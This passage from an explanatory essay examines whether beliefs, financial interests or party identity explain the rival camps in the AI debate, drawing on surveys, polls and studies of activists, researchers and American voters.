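Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they expect AI to develop differently. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that safeguards can keep up and good AI systems can block bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that rewrite themselves, and he thinks humanity would get no second chance after a failure. Disputes about AI companions were different because guests also disagreed about what counts as a real relationship.

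These results favour the belief explanation, but only for what people say in public. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers argue as they do. An investor who owns AI shares will seldom cite them as a reason for optimism and will talk about forecasts and causes like everyone else. The models also had to supply at least one unstated premise for 76 per cent of the conclusions, and speakers left values unstated more often than any other kind of premise. Koçak and colleagues reply that an earlier project, in which opposing experts debated for months, also found that the experts differed mainly over causes and forecasts.

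Those experts barely moved towards each other, but they were arguing about future events that no present fact could settle, so the result is only weak evidence against the idea that evidence changes minds.

People who agree about AI's power can also belong to opposing camps. In *VET*, Morris (2026) sorts popular stories about AI by whether they present it as good or bad, how capable it is in them and how fast it is expected to advance. Stories of "hype" and "doom" both describe a powerful technology that is improving quickly. A follower of e/acc and a follower of Yudkowsky can therefore agree about what AI will soon be able to do. They disagree about whether anyone can control it and, in some cases, about whether it would matter if machines replaced people.

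### Positions that follow money and some that do not

Some positions closely match their holders' financial interests, such as Marc Andreessen's opposition to regulation. Field's survey offers a small test among people with less at stake by comparing industry engineers and researchers with academics. On a five-point scale, the two groups' averages never differed by more than 0.43 points. Industry respondents agreed slightly more that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 against 3.27), but less that safety work wastes time (1.86 against 2.29). The averages imply that only 14 people from industry answered, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

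Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) make a more ambitious argument about money in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*. They argue that a network of investors, chipmakers, cloud companies and AI laboratories is gaining control over capital, energy, labour and computing. Even rivals in this network depend on each other. Microsoft, for example, is both OpenAI's partner and its competitor.

They argue that public disputes draw attention away from this network, and they describe five such "decoys": what AI really is, whether it is inevitable, how much work it will disrupt, whether it is safe, and how to regulate it. Critics who join these disputes help the network by treating AI as a single, momentous thing. Warnings of extinction, for instance, let companies present themselves as the people best placed to prevent it. Nobody needs to have planned this, and well-meaning critics create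 some of the decoys.

Knowing who gains from a dispute doesn't by itself show why people take part in it. A lawsuit may enrich the lawyers on both sides, but that doesn't explain why either client went to court. Looking at people who gave something up is a better way to learn whether interests explain the camps.

Money does not explain well why some people in these camps acted as they did. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it. He expected to lose shares that he estimated made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later let him keep them. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI, although at 75 he had less career to lose. In the ethics camp, Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in the dispute over "Stochastic Parrots". An OpenAI employee became the largest donor to a committee that wants to make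 AI-industry money toxic.

Such people are easy to find because their sacrifices made news. Employees who had doubts but stayed for the pay left no public record, so a handful of dissidents can't show how often people put conviction ahead of money. An apparent sacrifice can also turn out to be profitable. Anthropic's founders gave up senior jobs at OpenAI partly over safety, which looked like a sacrifice, but they now own much of a hugely valuable company. A defender of the interest explanation might also count the admiration dissidents gain from friends as an interest, but then little would distinguish this explanation from the one based on identity.

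Vertesi and colleagues can accept all these cases, since they expect sincere people to help the network unintentionally. That makes their argument hard to test, because a critic's sincerity could never count against it. The companies' behaviour is a better test, and their opposition to SB 1047 showed that they do not always welcome the legislation that the safety debate produces. They might still welcome the debate itself, so a weaker version of the decoy argument could be true. The argument is most useful as advice to examine who owns the chips, data centers and shares, which many arguments about extinction or bias leave out.

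Interests are also too easy to find after the fact. Critics say a company that opposes a rule is protecting its profits, and one that supports it wants to burden smaller rivals. Most of the biggest companies fought SB 1047, though they should have welcomed it if they wanted to burden smaller rivals. Elon Musk, who owned an AI company, supported it.

### Party identity and American opinion

Surveys are better for studying identity among the public than among activists, because pollsters routinely ask Americans which party they support. If party identity explained opinions about AI, Republicans and Democrats should be disagreeing more about it as their leaders take sides.

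There are some signs that opinion on AI is dividing by party. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports a June 2025 survey in which 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021. By 2026 Democrats were more likely to express concern on a related question, whether AI was developing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September poll of 2,140 adults by the research center AP-NORC, in which 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said that it was. In July, YouGov had found a smaller gap, with 68 per cent of Democrats and 56 per cent of Republicans saying so.

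Most Republicans have not followed Donald Trump far in siding with the AI industry, although the timing of his return to office in January 2025 suggests that people were following their parties. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that more than half of Republican voters think AI is moving too fast, whereas Trump has resisted slowing it down for fear of helping China. Majorities of both parties think it is moving too fast, so knowing someone's party would not change one's best guess about their answer.

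Few people seem to know of a party line on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent of adults trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better at handling it. Republicans and Democrats differed little in how much they cared about keeping AI under human control and having the government protect workers. They differed more over older party issues that AI now touches, with Republicans giving more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to the environment.

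Other studies disagree about how much party matters. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports a University of Massachusetts Amherst survey in which 66 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans wanted strict regulation. The researchers found no significant effect of party after adjusting for ideology, age and other characteristics. But ideology and party overlap so much that adjusting for ideology may have removed much of party's effect.

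By contrast, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of about 6,000 American and Canadian adults whose beliefs about AI's economic effects differed by party. The researchers, led by Sophie Borwein, sorted people into four groups by their answers. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies to prevent or delay job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and other help for workers. The two studies are compatible if Americans broadly agree that AI needs rules but disagree about whom it will hurt and which rules would help.

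State legislatures show how this kind of agreement can break down. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) draws on a survey of 129 state legislators and an analysis of AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022. The parties often cooperated at first because neither owned the issue and legislators deferred to academics, whom both sides trusted. Cooperation weakened as lobbying became better organised, legislators debated tougher rules, and AI became attached to subjects on which the parties already had fixed positions. On this account, party identity shapes opinion more once politicians have decided what kind of issue AI is.

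### Experiments on who is speaking

The identity explanation also predicts that people will judge the same message differently depending on who delivers it. Political scientists have good evidence that people do this in general. Dolan (2026), in *Conservatives' more rigid thinking styles*, reports that conservatives and liberals moved towards their own party's position about equally across dozens of issues.

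*Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* (Robison) reports three survey experiments in which people followed their party much less when they learned that lobbyists or donors had influenced its position. Both parties received AI money in 2026, which may be one reason so few people trust either of them on AI.

Most experiments involving AI have not tested people's views on the camps' demands. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that short messages implying ChatGPT was biased against a participant's party made the chatbot less persuasive, though it still changed some minds. University at Albany's *Study: Partisan Ties Shape How Voters View Campaign AI* (2026) reports that voters' reactions to AI in election campaigns depend on which party they believe is using it. These results show that party loyalty can affect how people respond to AI, but not that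 it determines whether they want a pause.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative accounts of AI's effect on the environment. The positive account made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies. As the belief explanation predicts, people evidently adjust their policy views to what they learn, at least on a question where they have not yet taken sides.

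*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, an experiment that ran from August to November 2026, comes closer to testing identity directly. Participants reflected on one of their identities, such as their economic identity, then answered questions about AI policy and divided $100 among four organisations. The public registration gives the design but no findings. An experiment on the camps themselves would show ethics researchers, safety researchers and accelerationists the same proposal for independent audits, and randomly vary whether it was attributed to Gebru, Yudkowsky or Andreessen.

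Without such an experiment, the evidence about activists comes from their actions, and many of them do not hold every view associated with their camp. Some people who signed the pause letter did not want a pause. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed the same statement against superintelligence. Émile Torres supported Stop AI while rejecting the longtermist case for preventing extinction. Identity seems to explain the contempt between camps, and whom people choose to work with, better than it explains their positions on particular questions.

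### Whether the public divides like the activists

The American public does not divide along the activists' lines. Accelerationists and their opponents are both prominent in the dispute, but only 8 per cent of adults in the AP-NORC poll and 2 per cent in YouGov's thought AI was developing too slowly. When a Fox News poll asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, about eight in ten chose careful development, though hardly anyone objects to care in the abstract. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that 65 per cent, including majorities of both parties, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

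The quarrel between the ethics and safety camps also has little counterpart in public opinion. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults gave high priority to protecting workers, and about as many did so for keeping AI under human control. People may rank extinction below other worries, as they did in the Seismic survey, without seeing a conflict between them.

This agreement is less useful to campaigners than it looks, because someone who says that AI is moving too fast may want better labels on chatbots and have no interest in a treaty. The public is also divided over who should oversee AI, the question activists and lobbyists are fighting over. When Fox News asked voters, 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent the states and 24 per cent Congress.

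The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* suggests that Republican candidates lose support by promoting faster AI. The institute campaigns against federal preemption, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion. The survey also found that voters agreed more with statements by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley than with one by Andreessen. Each speaker's statement was different, so it's unclear whether voters were responding to the speaker or to what was said.

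### Limits of the evidence

Research on the activists and experts relies on small and unusual samples. Field's comparison of employers includes about seven safety researchers, and Koçak and colleagues studied only speakers chosen by one podcast host. Few of these studies include the homeowners, union members and parents who made up much of the opposition to AI in 2026.

Much of the history of the camps also comes from posts on X and on forums such as LessWrong. These are useful because they are dated and weren't written for researchers. But people who post constantly are likely to be more committed and quarrelsome than people who share their views but post less, which would make identity look more important than it is. The co-authorship study of safety and ethics researchers avoids that problem, but it measures who works together, which can reflect training as easily as loyalty.

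Many of the researchers who study the camps belong to one. Field did the survey during an AI safety fellowship, which funded it, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the same fellowship. Vertesi and colleagues use Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL thesis to describe the beliefs of people who build AI. Membership gives researchers access and knowledge that outsiders lack, and it doesn't make their findings false. But it may influence which explanation they test, since Field asked whether sceptics lacked knowledge and Vertesi and colleagues asked who was gaining power.

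Little comparable work covers countries outside the United States and Britain. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that Europeans' support for legal rules depended more on whether they considered existing regulation adequate than on ideology. This supports the belief explanation less than it seems to, because calling present rules inadequate is close to asking for more. Morris notes that attitudes in China and parts of the Global South differ greatly from American ones, and that Europeans worry about depending on foreign data centers. The American evidence on party comes from a period when one president strongly backed the industry. In a country where the governing party wants strict rules, or where voters have no real choice of party, the relative importance of beliefs, interests and identities could be very different.
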